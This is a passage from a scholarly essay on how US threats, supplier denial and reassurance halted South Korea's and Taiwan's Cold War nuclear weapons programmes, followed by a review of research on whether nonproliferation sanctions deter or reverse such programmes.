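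Habib and Lord saw "an element of bluff" in this and thought Park expected the Americans to give up first. They considered asking for a delay, which would have let Park save face, or accepting the plant under strict controls. Sneider favoured a delay of two or three years and a hint that Washington understood why South Korea might want a nuclear option later. Habib and Lord rejected the hint because it would have condoned the weapons programme and invited further demands. The department's scientific bureau was less sure that Park had decided to build a bomb, and asked how hard the United States could legitimately press a treaty member over a small plant consistent with peaceful use.

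On 2 December, while travelling in China with President Gerald Ford, Kissinger chose to press harder. Ambassador Sneider was to see the prime minister and then, if necessary, Park. Sneider saw the prime minister on 8 December, and soon afterwards Assistant Secretary Philip Habib raised the matter with Park's chief secretary, according to *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975).

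Within days South Korea asked for "concrete information" about the American nuclear aid it would get if it cancelled the plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). In a cable of 19 December, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (1975), the State Department told Ambassador Sneider that the request might be the first sign of a change of mind, or a way to draw the Americans into long talks while merely deferring the plant. It told him to seek a promise of cancellation before discussing aid in detail, and to call on Park as soon as possible. It did not rule out a concession to save Park's face.

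By 14 January 1976 Deputy Prime Minister Nam said that the government had come a "long way". In a cable that the State Department (1976) relayed to Ottawa, Sneider reported that Nam still wanted assurances about American help and more time. Nam was also worried about the 26 January deadline for signing the CANDU agreement. He said the Blue House would blame Washington if Canada refused to sign because of the French plant. South Korea cancelled the French contract that month, and Canada signed. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister agreed they had delivered a "knockout blow".

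South Korea had heard the threat to the Kori-2 loan in September and still refused in October, so the threat alone cannot explain the change. In December the Americans took it to more senior officials, which probably made it more believable. But France was also stalling. Between 10 and 12 December a Korean nuclear official met Saint-Gobain's representative in Japan and learned that Giscard was withholding approval. Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave up when it became clear that France would not honour the contract.

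Denial therefore probably mattered a great deal, but the French delay and the tougher American approach came in the same week, so the order of events cannot separate their effects. They would also have reinforced each other. In the stopping condition, a plant that might never arrive lowers V, which makes the same threat to the loan and the Canadian reactor more effective. In January, Nam was worried about Canada and American assurances, which suggests that the threats still mattered after the French plant had become less likely.

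### What stopped and what continued

According to the CIA report, Project 890 continued for eleven months after the plant was cancelled, until Park suspended the whole weapons programme in December 1976. Hayes and Moon attribute the suspension mainly to American demonstrations of commitment. After North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at Panmunjom in August 1976, the United States put its forces on high alert, sent warships to the Korean coast and flew B-52 bombers towards the North on practice runs. The response was stronger than Park had expected. They also mention an American threat, delivered by the military early that year, to cut off support for South Korea's nuclear power programme.

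The CIA added two less flattering reasons, which were that the weapons team had performed badly and that South Korea had no immediate need for a bomb. So the suspension came when the project looked less likely to succeed, the United States looked more reliable as a protector, and defying it still looked risky. It is hard to say which of these was decisive. Reassurance alone seems not to have been enough, since Schlesinger had given Park plenty of it in August 1975, before both refusals.

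Less than two months later, on 26 January 1977, the new president, Jimmy Carter, put that reassurance in doubt by ordering a plan to remove American nuclear weapons and an infantry division from South Korea. The CIA thought Seoul's hints about a Korean bomb were meant to calm the public and make Washington reconsider, and it found no sign of new weapons research. Park and Carter's advisers resisted the withdrawal, as History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted* describes. Carter removed about 1,500 troops before reversing the policy in 1979.

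Some of the work resumed. The missile engineers got permission to continue in September 1977 and began test flights in April 1978. The former bomb designers moved to conventional high explosives, which would be useful experience if the nuclear programme restarted. South Korea also bought lasers that the CIA thought might be the start of a small enrichment effort. But as of June 1978 the agency had found no evidence of weapons design, attempts to acquire reprocessing, or a stockpile of fissile material. It said the leadership tolerated the remaining research because it kept options open without committing anyone to a bomb.

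The larger break came after the 1980 coup. In 1981 the new ruler, General Chun Doo-hwan, still anxious for American recognition, cut back the atomic research institute and scrapped what remained of the weapons and missile programmes. Some experiments continued, and Wikipedia's *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction* dates the last illegal weapons-related ones to 2000. South Korea disclosed them to the IAEA in 2004, and they involved only tiny quantities of material.

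The pressure of 1975 and 1976 therefore kept South Korea from acquiring a source of plutonium, the part of the project that outsiders could most easily withhold, but it did not end South Korean interest in the bomb.

### Was the programme for sale?

Some historians doubt that Park ever expected to keep the plant. Choi (2014), in *The first nuclear crisis in the Korean Peninsula, 1975–76*, argues that the leadership decided to use its young nuclear programme as a bargaining chip. Choi and Lee add that Seoul signalled it would stop, then delayed doing so officially while it discussed compensation, and worked with the French atomic energy commission to get as much as possible from Washington. If they are right, the case is weaker evidence for the power of threats, because Park valued the programme mainly for what he could get in exchange for it.

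Several facts fit this reading. Park's June 1975 warning about losing American nuclear protection appeared in an American newspaper, which suggests he meant Washington to read it. Hahm hinted at cancellation in October. In December, the government's questions were about how much help it would receive.

The secrecy is harder to explain if the programme was a bargaining card, which is of no use until the other side knows about it. Park hid the programme for several years, and the missile team passed up useful American radar technology for fear of exposure. Blue House staff seem to have hoped to keep the programme. The CIA reported that they compared South Korea with Israel, which continued to receive American military aid despite suspicions about its nuclear work, and concluded that Washington would eventually tolerate an independent Korean capability too.

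South Korea also seems to have received little for cancelling the plant. Korean and American officials held two rounds of working-level talks in 1976, after the cancellation, but did not revise the nuclear agreement as South Korea had wanted. South Korea would probably have received much of the rest of its reward, including Kori-2 and the Canadian reactor, even if it had never ordered the plant. The main concession may have been a firmer American defence commitment. Choi and Lee note that Ford assured Seoul that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay. Park valued that assurance highly, but Carter's election soon put it in doubt.

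The most plausible view is that Park wanted the ability to build a bomb but had not decided whether to use it, keep it in reserve or trade it away. The CIA thought Park had decided in 1974 to acquire that ability as a precaution, without deciding to build a bomb. The view that he wanted something to bargain with explains the haggling of December and January well, but it does not show that he would have made a trade without pressure. If Washington had made no threats, South Korea could have had both the plant and the loan.

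### The restraint today

South Korea's fear of abandonment has outlasted the Cold War, and the country could now build a weapon far more quickly. Burr mentions 2016 estimates of about six months to a year and a half. North Korea now has nuclear weapons. South Korean polls since 2022 have generally found that a majority favours a national nuclear arsenal, often around 70 percent, though support tends to fall when pollsters mention sanctions or the loss of American troops.

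In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said publicly that South Korea might build nuclear weapons if the threat from the North grew worse. Three months later the United States promised Seoul a larger role in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As in the settlement of the 1970s, South Korea accepted restraint in return for American reassurance. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has said that South Korea will not seek nuclear weapons.

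The United States has meanwhile become more relaxed about the technology. Choi and Lee describe a revised 2015 nuclear agreement that opened the way to some reprocessing and to enrichment up to 20 percent, although South Korea still needs American consent. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park 2025) presents wider cooperation as a partnership for a carbon-neutral era. In November 2025 the two governments announced that Washington had approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines and would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing.

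Neither step authorises a weapon, and Seoul has said the submarines will carry conventional arms. But in 1975 the United States rejected even a pilot reprocessing plant open to American inspectors. If South Korea acquires enrichment or reprocessing, foreign suppliers will have less to withhold, and whether it refrains from building a weapon will depend more on what it fears losing and whether it trusts the United States to protect it.

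## Taiwan: repeated promises and repeated inspections

South Korea cancelled a single plant after a long argument, whereas Taiwan promised the United States in 1973, 1976, 1977, 1978 and 1988 that it would not work on nuclear weapons. After each of the first four promises, American officials found something that made them doubt it. Pledged restraint means only that a government has said it will stop, while verified restraint means that outsiders have checked that it did.

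### A reactor with little to research

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, alarmed Taiwan's rulers, who had lost the Chinese civil war to the Communists in 1949. President Chiang Kai-shek told American officials that a single attack could wipe Taiwan out, as Mike Weber recounts in Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*. By 1966 Chiang had started a weapons project at the Chungshan Institute, a defence ministry laboratory. The next year his science adviser, Wu Ta-you, talked him out of a $140 million plan by arguing that it cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with Washington.

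The military kept trying. In 1969 Canada sold a 40-megawatt research reactor, the same model India used for its 1974 nuclear test, to the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, a nominally civilian body under military control. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) reproduces an American embassy report from February 1973, two months before the reactor began operating. The embassy had learned that Taiwan treated the reactor as a military secret, and that people were commenting on its lack of a research programme.

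The State Department had already asked the CIA for an assessment, a few months after President Nixon's visit to Beijing. According to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), the agency's analysts judged in November 1972 that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. They thought that the Canadian reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but that Taiwan was unlikely to have a deliverable weapon before 1978. They also doubted that Taiwan would test a device or stockpile weapons, since that might provoke Beijing and alienate Washington.

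Farley (2019), in *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, similarly writes that Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, too quickly for anyone to stop it, but had not decided to build one. This made its promises hard to judge. Taiwan could truthfully deny building a weapon while assembling what one would require, and most of the pieces had a civilian explanation.

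### Three years of assurances

Taiwan still lacked a reprocessing plant, and in November 1972 a West German diplomat told the State Department that it was negotiating with a German firm for one. Taiwan's atomic energy council called the plant small, but other reports suggested it could handle fifty tons of fuel a year. The American ambassador warned that buying it could jeopardise Taiwan's nuclear power industry, and Washington also pressed the West German government. On 7 February 1973 American diplomats in Bonn reported that the firm had withdrawn under pressure from the West German foreign ministry. The next day Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, said his government had decided not to buy the plant. As with the French plant in South Korea, it is hard to tell how much the warnings to Taiwan achieved, because the supplier withdrew.

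By October Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies instead, and Washington sent a study team. In 1999 Burr was unsure whether this visit took place, but documents released later show that it did, in November 1973. The team told Shen it had heard hints that some officials saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open, and warned him that American nuclear cooperation was at risk. Shen replied that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea. William Gleysteen, an American diplomat on the team, would not guarantee that Taiwan had given it up for good.

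In the summer of 1976 American embassies picked up signs that Taiwan was again trying to buy a reprocessing plant, and the IAEA's head of safeguards found hints of secret reprocessing work at its nuclear energy institute. The State Department concluded that the institute was secretly trying to acquire the technology. In September Ambassador Leonard Unger demanded that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. By Weber's account, the Americans also threatened Taiwan's wider relations with the United States, including security. On 12 September Taiwan promised that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of the late Chiang Kai-shek, repeated the promise to Unger within days, and his cabinet declared it publicly.

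The State Department had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurance he received, because it planned to keep checking. In October Chiang offered to host American scientists at Taiwan's expense and let them work anywhere in the nuclear field. Unger feared that resident experts would look like a vote of no confidence in the IAEA, so he suggested periodic visits by American teams instead.

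### The 1977 agreement

Less than four months after the September pledge, the State Department learned that the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing. An American team inspected Taiwan's facilities that January. When the team explained Washington's stricter attitude toward certain kinds of research, the institute's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes".

Soon afterwards an inspector, probably from the IAEA, found an exit from the reactor's spent fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. According to the documents that Burr collected, this opening and some deceptive practices at the reactor made it possible to divert fuel for secret reprocessing. As of March 1977 inspectors had found no actual diversion. The Diplomat's *Declassified* reports that inspectors detected attempts to use the fuel outside the facility, but Burr's documents do not support that claim.

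On 26 March the State Department instructed Unger to demand much more than another pledge. Taiwan was to:

- end all work leading to reprocessing, enrichment or the production of heavy water;
- suspend the reactor and transfer all its plutonium to the United States;
- place every present and future nuclear facility under its nuclear agreement with the United States;
- avoid anything that, after consultation with Washington, turned out to be useful for a nuclear explosive.

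*The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) reports that the department drafted the reply it wanted from Chiang. Chiang accepted the basic demands in April, but the two governments exchanged notes from March to May, so accounts date the agreement to different months. Taiwan shut down the reactor and closed a laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium. Most of the institute's staff believed the reactor shutdown was for routine maintenance.

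The United States meant to watch Taiwan closely under the terms for restarting the reactor, which are set out in the State Department's December cable *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977). Taiwan would ship its spent fuel, at its own expense, to a site that the United States chose. Until then, workers would move fuel into dry storage often enough to leave no more than about fifty irradiated elements in the pond. The IAEA would measure the fuel, watch the transfers and seal each container. American officials had also reviewed the institute's research plans, and they barred chemical analysis of irradiated fuel until both sides agreed on how to distinguish it from reprocessing. American inspectors would keep "unlimited access" to all Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which was far more than the IAEA's routine inspections allowed.

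### Enrichment, and Chiang's complaint

In the summer of 1978 another American team came across research on laser isotope separation, which uses finely tuned lasers to pick out uranium-235. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance responded in a letter to Chiang, by then president, which is in the State Department's cable of 5 September, *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978). Vance accepted that the work was not a deliberate attempt to get round the agreement, since the status of such research had been unclear. But he warned that another such case would make Washington consider ending all nuclear exports. An export licence for more Taiwanese power reactors was awaiting approval at the time. Unger was also to complain that, fifteen months on, the institute had still not converted a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal, which has few civilian uses.

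Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang said the Americans should take his word. He said Taiwan's vulnerability and "unique relationship" with the United States let them treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week he promised in writing that his government had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device".

It is unclear whether Taiwan had broken its word this time. State Department intelligence officers found no evidence that month of a weapons programme or of an attempt to make fissile material. But the department's diplomats in Taipei concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping its weapons option open. A laboratory for plutonium metal would have helped it do that.

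Chiang's complaint was also a fair explanation of why the inspections were possible. Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence and for most of the enriched uranium in its power reactors. After Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, the IAEA came under pressure to end its contacts with Taiwan, and its safeguards there operated through an agreement that included the United States. Other suppliers needed those safeguards before they could sell, so Taiwan could not easily escape American conditions by buying elsewhere. When West German firms wanted reactor business in 1980, American officials proposed requiring Washington's approval for each addition to the safeguarded inventory.

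Burr adds that secrecy helped, because Chiang was an autocrat who could make concessions without having to defend them in public. Secrecy probably made each concession easier, but it also let officials who disliked the policy work around it unseen. General Tang, the director of the Chungshan Institute, had opposed the American visit and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons.

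### Pressure after the treaty

In December 1978, three months after Chiang's written promise, President Carter announced that the United States would recognise Beijing. Official relations with Taipei ended on 1 January 1979, and the defence treaty lapsed a year later. Washington did not intend this as punishment for the nuclear work. But Taiwan had given way on nearly every nuclear demand and still lost its treaty, so a Taiwanese official could reasonably have asked whether complying had done Taiwan any good. At a defence symposium that January, one senior official said that Taiwan need not keep its promise strictly "and suffer", though others there disagreed.

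American pressure still worked at this point because the treaty was only part of what Taiwan stood to lose. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, lists the other consequences of defiance. Taiwan would have lost its closest partner, the fuel for its power reactors and essential imports for its defence and civilian industries, while facing a more dangerous China.

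Arms sales may have given the United States more leverage over Taiwan than the treaty did. A protector may be reluctant to take a step as drastic as cancelling a treaty, but it can delay or refuse arms shipments one at a time. In 1982 the United States told Beijing that it would gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan. President Reagan privately wrote that "We keep our promises to Taiwan", according to the Global Taiwan Institute. But Taiwan still needed the weapons and could no longer take the next sale for granted.

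Weber argues in Thinking Taiwan that fear of abandonment kept the programme alive. American forces on the island fell from about 8,000 to 4,619 in 1974 and to fewer than 1,000 by 1977, and the last left in 1979. American officials noted that Taiwan's fears would persist while "our protection becomes increasingly less credible".

The timing fits, but "revived" is too strong a word for the 1980s. The project began in 1966, when the treaty and the garrison were both in place, and Albright and Stricker say the 1977 agreement forced only a temporary halt to the secret weapons design work. Better evidence for Weber's view is General Hau Pei-tsun's 1985 order that the nuclear energy institute become able to produce weapons within three to six months, the longest the military believed it could hold out against a Chinese attack. A planner who counted on prompt American help would have had less need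 for such a deadline. In the stopping condition, the loss of the treaty probably raised B, the value of a weapon, while L, the loss that Washington could inflict, remained large.

### What the inspectors missed

The 1977 agreement concentrated on fissile material. Computer simulations and experiments with conventional explosives are much easier to hide or explain away, and Taiwan relied on both. After returning to Taiwan in 1977, Chang Hsien-yi, an army officer with an American doctorate in nuclear engineering, led the work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions.

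The reactor also kept running. The December 1977 terms allowed it to use natural uranium for up to two years while the two governments prepared to convert it to a fuel less suited to making plutonium. Ten years later they were still discussing the conversion. In March 1986, a year after Hau's order, State Department official John Negroponte reported that the reactor was discharging 180 spent fuel rods a year and that about 2,000 were in storage. He considered the safeguards adequate and described other discussions with Taiwan as very upbeat (Negroponte 1986, *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*).

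Taiwan was then building, or would soon build, a secret plant to separate plutonium from those rods. Burr and Weber date the start of construction to 1987, while Albright and Stricker's summary gives only the decade, the 1980s. Preparations may well have begun earlier, given the date of the order.

American intelligence knew more than the inspectors did. Chang told Eric Cheung of CNN that he became a CIA informant in 1984, but other accounts date his spying to the 1970s or his recruitment to sometime in the early 1980s. Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* gives the fullest chronology. Chang turned down an approach in 1969 or 1970 without knowing that it came from the CIA. In 1980 he agreed to talk and took a lie-detector test. From 1984 he met a case officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei, where he answered questions and handed over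 photographs of documents. If he was not the source in the 1970s, the United States probably had another one.

Chang told the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* that the Americans already had the evidence and needed him to corroborate it. His corroboration mattered a great deal because Taiwan's government had a civilian explanation for everything. Albright told Cheung that Chang gave Washington evidence that Taiwan could not deny. Even inspectors with unlimited access have to know which building to ask about, and an informant can tell them what the people inside have orders to do.

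American officials had predicted that Taiwan's nuclear weapons work would resume whenever their supervision and pressure relaxed. They were right, although formal supervision never really stopped. Taiwan complied several times, and some of that compliance was real, since it closed laboratories and shut down the reactor for months. But the compliance lasted only while the United States kept checking, and by the 1980s inspection visits and seals were no longer enough without an informant inside the program.

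### January 1988

According to Albright and Stricker, the Reagan administration decided in 1987 to end the programme. Chiang Ching-kuo was dying, and American officials feared that General Hau would seize power and order a bomb. Chang's wife and children left for Japan on 8 January 1988, and he flew to the United States the next day on a false passport. Burr's 1999 collection dates his escape to 1987, but later accounts correct this. Chiang died on 13 January. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, a reformer with a weaker hold on the military, gave Reagan written guarantees.

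The BBC reports that Taiwan gave in within a month and had been one or two years from a bomb. That estimate must assume a finished separation plant, because Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium at the new facility when American officials found it.

Taiwan took longer to dismantle the program than to agree to end it. On 24 March, the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) relayed a New York Times report that Taiwan had stopped building the secret plant and shut the reactor. A catalogue of declassified cables from ISCAP (2014), the US government's declassification appeals panel, dates an American message about that story to March 1987, which must be an error for 1988. It also lists messages on decommissioning the reactor in March 1988, shipping out its heavy water in May and June, and visits to the Chungshan Institute in October.

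Lee made promises, as Chiang had, but this time Taiwan also lost the means to break them quickly. Workers filled the separation plant with concrete, which took fifty trucks and most of the concrete the island produced that day. Most of the reactor's spent fuel left Taiwan over the next few years. Albright and Stricker think Taiwan would now need several years to rebuild what it had.

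## How much threats explain across all countries

South Korea and Taiwan had both begun weapons work before the United States made them stop. Threats may have had a larger effect on governments that considered building a bomb, expected trouble with Washington and never began. Those governments are hard to find in the archives because there were no plant cancellations or diplomatic demands to record.

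In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller uses statistical evidence to argue that American sanctions have seldom ended a nuclear weapons programme but have deterred other states from starting one. If so, South Korea and Taiwan are unusual, and American pressure has mostly worked by preventing programmes that cannot be observed because they never began.

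### Why sanctions hit the least vulnerable states

The argument starts from a change in American law. Until the mid-1970s, the United States rarely punished countries for seeking a bomb, so a government could reasonably doubt that it would be punished. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Congress passed a series of laws requiring penalties. One of the first, sponsored by Senator Stuart Symington in 1976, cut off most aid to countries that imported enrichment or reprocessing technology without accepting international safeguards.

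From then on, a government considering a weapons programme had to expect punishment, which would hurt more if it relied heavily on the United States. Miller measures this reliance by trade with the United States, American economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. The governments that relied most on the United States had the most to lose, so they did not start programmes. Those that went ahead had little to lose, or wanted a bomb badly enough to accept the loss. American sanctions then fell on these governments and usually failed. Drezner described this selection effect for economic threats in general, but here it occurs earlier, when a government decides whether to start a programme.

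*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, reports the book's finding that sanctions against nuclear programmes already under way succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 percent. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002. Fuhrmann compares judging sanctions by this rate to judging traffic laws by the number of speeding tickets, which ignores everyone who slowed down to avoid one.

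Imposed sanctions can still work if the government misjudged something when it started. It may have thought punishment unlikely, as Miller argues South Korea and Taiwan did, because both began before the American laws. Or it may have expected only American sanctions and then faced much broader ones, as Iraq did and, for a time, Iran. All four governments gave way at least partly, so the count of three must leave one out. With so few cases, adding it back would raise the success rate from 14 to 18 percent.

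An invented example shows how far a success rate can mislead. Suppose that twenty governments would each build a bomb if nobody threatened them. Each values the project at 8, and forgoing it would lower the chance of punishment by 0.7. Fifteen depend on the great power and would lose 20 if it punished them, while the other five would lose only 4. Forgoing the project saves each dependent state an expected 14 (0.7 × 20), which is more than the project is worth, so by the stopping condition it has good reason never to start. Forgoing it saves each of the other five only 2.8, so they go ahead.

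Suppose one of the fifteen governments thinks the threat is a bluff and starts a programme, then stops when the great power imposes sanctions. The great power has now sanctioned six governments and stopped one, a success rate of 17 percent. But only five programmes remain, and there would have been twenty without the threat. If that one government had believed the threat from the beginning, the policy would have worked slightly better, but its measured success rate would have been zero.

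The example assumes what Miller has to prove, that the fourteen quiet governments would otherwise have built bombs. If they had never wanted bombs, the record of punishments would look the same. The low success rate is therefore consistent with Miller's theory, but also with sanctions being nearly useless. Better evidence comes from which states started programmes, and when.

### Who started, and when

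According to a Brown University profile of the researcher Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. It names Iran and Iraq, neither of which depended much on the United States. Miller adds in the roundtable that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s.

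In a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, Miller finds that states dependent on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions laws were in place. The analysis compares dependent states with other states, before and after the laws. This helps rule out two other explanations, because a general loss of interest in nuclear weapons should have affected both groups, and a permanent difference between the groups should have appeared before the laws as well as after. In the doctoral dissertation behind the article, Miller (2014) concludes that deterrence by sanctions largely accounts for the decline in new programmes.

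"Largely" is a strong word for this evidence, because the sample contains thousands of country-years but very few programme starts, so the result depends on a handful of governments. Deciding what counts as a start also takes judgement. South Korean scientists carried out small illegal experiments as late as 2000, for example, and a broader definition might treat some of that work as a programme.

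There is even less evidence about what governments were thinking. Julia Macdonald points out in the roundtable that Miller often infers whether a government believed a threat from whether it complied. Taiwan might have believed the early American threats and continued anyway, because it expected the United States to abandon it whatever it did or thought it could hide the work. Miller agrees that the book would have been better with more documents from the threatened governments, and attributes their absence to secrecy and language barriers. The problem is worse for states that never started a weapons program, since an official who dismisses the idea in conversation may leave no document.

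### What else changed

The effects of the sanctions laws are difficult to separate from those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, only six years before the first of those laws. Miller's model includes both treaty membership and dependence on the United States, and each significantly reduces the odds that a state will pursue a bomb. Fuhrmann replies that the treaty may also have changed expectations for states that had not joined, and made it easier to justify punishing any state that pursued one.

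The treaty does not seem to have been enough without sanctions, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976. But several of the most worrying states had not yet ratified it, so those six years are a weak test of what the treaty could do once nearly every state had joined.

Supplier controls are a more serious rival explanation. In the mid-1970s the main exporters of nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrict sensitive sales. In the roundtable, Miller names seven countries that obtained enrichment or reprocessing technology from America's European allies before 1980, including Israel, Pakistan, Taiwan and Brazil, but knows of no clear case since then in which a European government backed such a transfer. Jayita Sarkar doubts that American policy deserves much credit for the 1970s, when many suppliers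 still wanted to sell to almost anyone.

Miller asks why supplier controls would have held back only states aligned with the United States, given that the Soviet Union and Japan also belonged to the suppliers' group. One answer is that denying supplies lowers every buyer's chance of success, but should first deter states for which the project was only just worthwhile. Protected allies are likely to be among them, because they usually need a bomb less than states without a protector do. Supplier controls could therefore have produced part of the pattern that Miller attributes to threats. The effects of controls and threats are as hard to separate here as they were in South Korea and Taiwan.

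Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if Washington had let its friends acquire nuclear weapons, Moscow would have let its own friends do the same, and both would have lost influence without gaining much. The two therefore cooperated in discouraging everybody. A committee that advised President Lyndon Johnson on nuclear weapons after China's 1964 test recognised that American efforts would work only with Soviet help. Soviet restraint would also have made a bomb less valuable to American allies, because their local enemies were less likely to get one, and it probably made American threats easier to make and more effective. But the cooperation dates from the 1960s, so it cannot easily explain why dependent states in particular stopped starting programmes a decade later.

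Dependence on the United States may also reflect how a government builds its power. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that governments which rely on trade and foreign investment for their power tend to avoid nuclear weapons, while inward-looking governments are more likely to want them. Trade-oriented governments also tend to trade more with the United States, and they might have avoided nuclear weapons without any threat. Miller's own description of the later aspirants as "insulated, inward-looking regimes" would fit Solingen's theory just as well.

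The timing somewhat favours Miller. South Korea and Taiwan were already building export economies when they pursued the bomb, so an outward-looking policy did not stop them from starting. But the two theories overlap. A trading government avoids the bomb partly because it fears losing its markets, and Miller describes foreign threats to close those markets. Solingen would add that such a government's domestic supporters, including exporters and bankers, want good foreign relations anyway. If so, a great power could not expect the same result from threatening an equally dependent state whose rulers cared little about exporters.

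American enforcement was also patchy. Sarkar lists several exceptions, including President Carter's waivers to let nuclear fuel exports to India continue and the later leniency toward Pakistan. Sarkar thinks the economic troubles of the 1970s weakened American leverage over Western Europe and Japan, whose help Washington needed to manage the world economy. Miller accepts that enforcement was uneven but replies that the change in policy was still large. Before 1964 the United States rarely threatened anyone over nuclear weapons and even considered helping France build them. The exceptions matter mostly for states important enough to hope for similar treatment, which a small ally with little to offer would have been unwise to count on.

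### West Germany and the limits of protection

In Miller's theory, reliance on the United States matters mainly because it makes a state vulnerable. American protection might instead restrain states by reassuring them. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that reassurance alone is not enough. Miller (2016) reports in *Article Review 50* that twelve of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons.

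West Germany is Gerzhoy's main case. It had a treaty guarantee, and it hosted hundreds of thousands of American troops as well as American nuclear weapons. NATO arrangements gave West German troops physical access to some of those weapons. The United States also clearly shared West Germany's only serious enemy, the Soviet Union. West German leaders were still interested in a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s. Gerzhoy argues that an ally in a dangerous place can never be sure its protector will stay, however strong the commitment looks, so it wants its own weapon as well as a guarantee.

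According to Gerzhoy, the United States got West Germany to stop seeking nuclear weapons by threatening to abandon it militarily if it continued and promising to maintain or increase American protection if it stopped. Whether this works depends on how much the ally relies on its protector for defence. In the stopping condition, the threat keeps L and q high while the assurance keeps r low.

Miller finds the history convincing but asks what counted as assurance. Gerzhoy stresses troops and consultation on strategy. West Germany had both, yet it seems to have considered seeking nuclear weapons again when the Johnson administration dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for NATO members to share control of a nuclear fleet. Assurance may therefore have required something close to a share in the weapons. Miller also asks why an ally would start seeking nuclear weapons if it could foresee the threat.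 Allies in the 1950s and 1960s probably could not foresee it, because Washington did not yet have a reputation for punishing its allies.

*Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) studies several American allies, mainly West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and finds that American coercion did less to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons than other scholars had assumed. Preventing an ally from starting a programme is easier than stopping one that has begun. For prevention, Lanoszka emphasises conventional American forces stationed nearby, which make the promise of protection believable. An ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States helps most in stopping a programme that has begun.

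Miller agrees that prevention is easier than reversal and that dependence matters, but differs on why dependent allies held back. An ally that never started a weapons program because it felt safe would look almost identical from outside to one that never started because it feared losing its protection, and the same garrison could produce both feelings. Historians looking for coercion will find spoken threats and cancelled loans, but they may miss the effect of a well-known law that could deter for decades without a confrontation. The case histories may therefore undercount threats, while Miller's statistics may attribute to threats some of the restraint that reassurance produced.

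Scholars disagree less about West Germany than about the general pattern. Gerzhoy's evidence makes it hard to believe that protection alone was enough there. But it does not show that protection was unimportant, because a threat to withdraw it would have meant little if West Germany had not believed in it.

### Threats against programmes already under way

Petrovics examined programmes that already existed, using data from 1945 to 2012. The measure of progress was a state's enrichment and reprocessing facilities. If it built, reopened or enlarged one, the study counted an expansion, and if it closed or shrank one, a roll-back. Petrovics then compared what happened in the year after a state faced each of ten policies. The raw frequencies for six of them, as percentages of the years in which states did or did not face the policy, are as follows:

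| Policy | Expansion without it | Expansion with it | Roll-back without it | Roll-back with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 14.4 | 16.4 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Explicit military threat | 14.4 | 23.1 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Military dispute | 10.5 | 16.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 14.1 | 15.5 | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| Limited defence cooperation agreement | 14.9 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
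| Foreign aid | 15.7 | 12.7 | 9.2 | 5.9 |

Petrovics concludes that coercion often backfires and that offers of lasting cooperation work better. The proposed reason is that the target judges the great power's intentions by its policies. A threat makes the great power look dangerous, which gives the target more reason to want a bomb, while a long-term agreement makes it look peaceful. A single payment of aid is very little evidence of how it will behave in the future, which may be why aid does poorly.

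This reasoning bears on an argument between Coe and Miller in the roundtable. Coe holds that rewards and punishments are mirror images, so a large and credible enough reward should work wherever a punishment would. That is correct in a simple calculation of gains and losses. But if a threat also makes the target more afraid, it makes the weapon more valuable to the target, and a reward of the same size does not. Miller does not claim that rewards are generally worse, and thinks they mattered in Iran.

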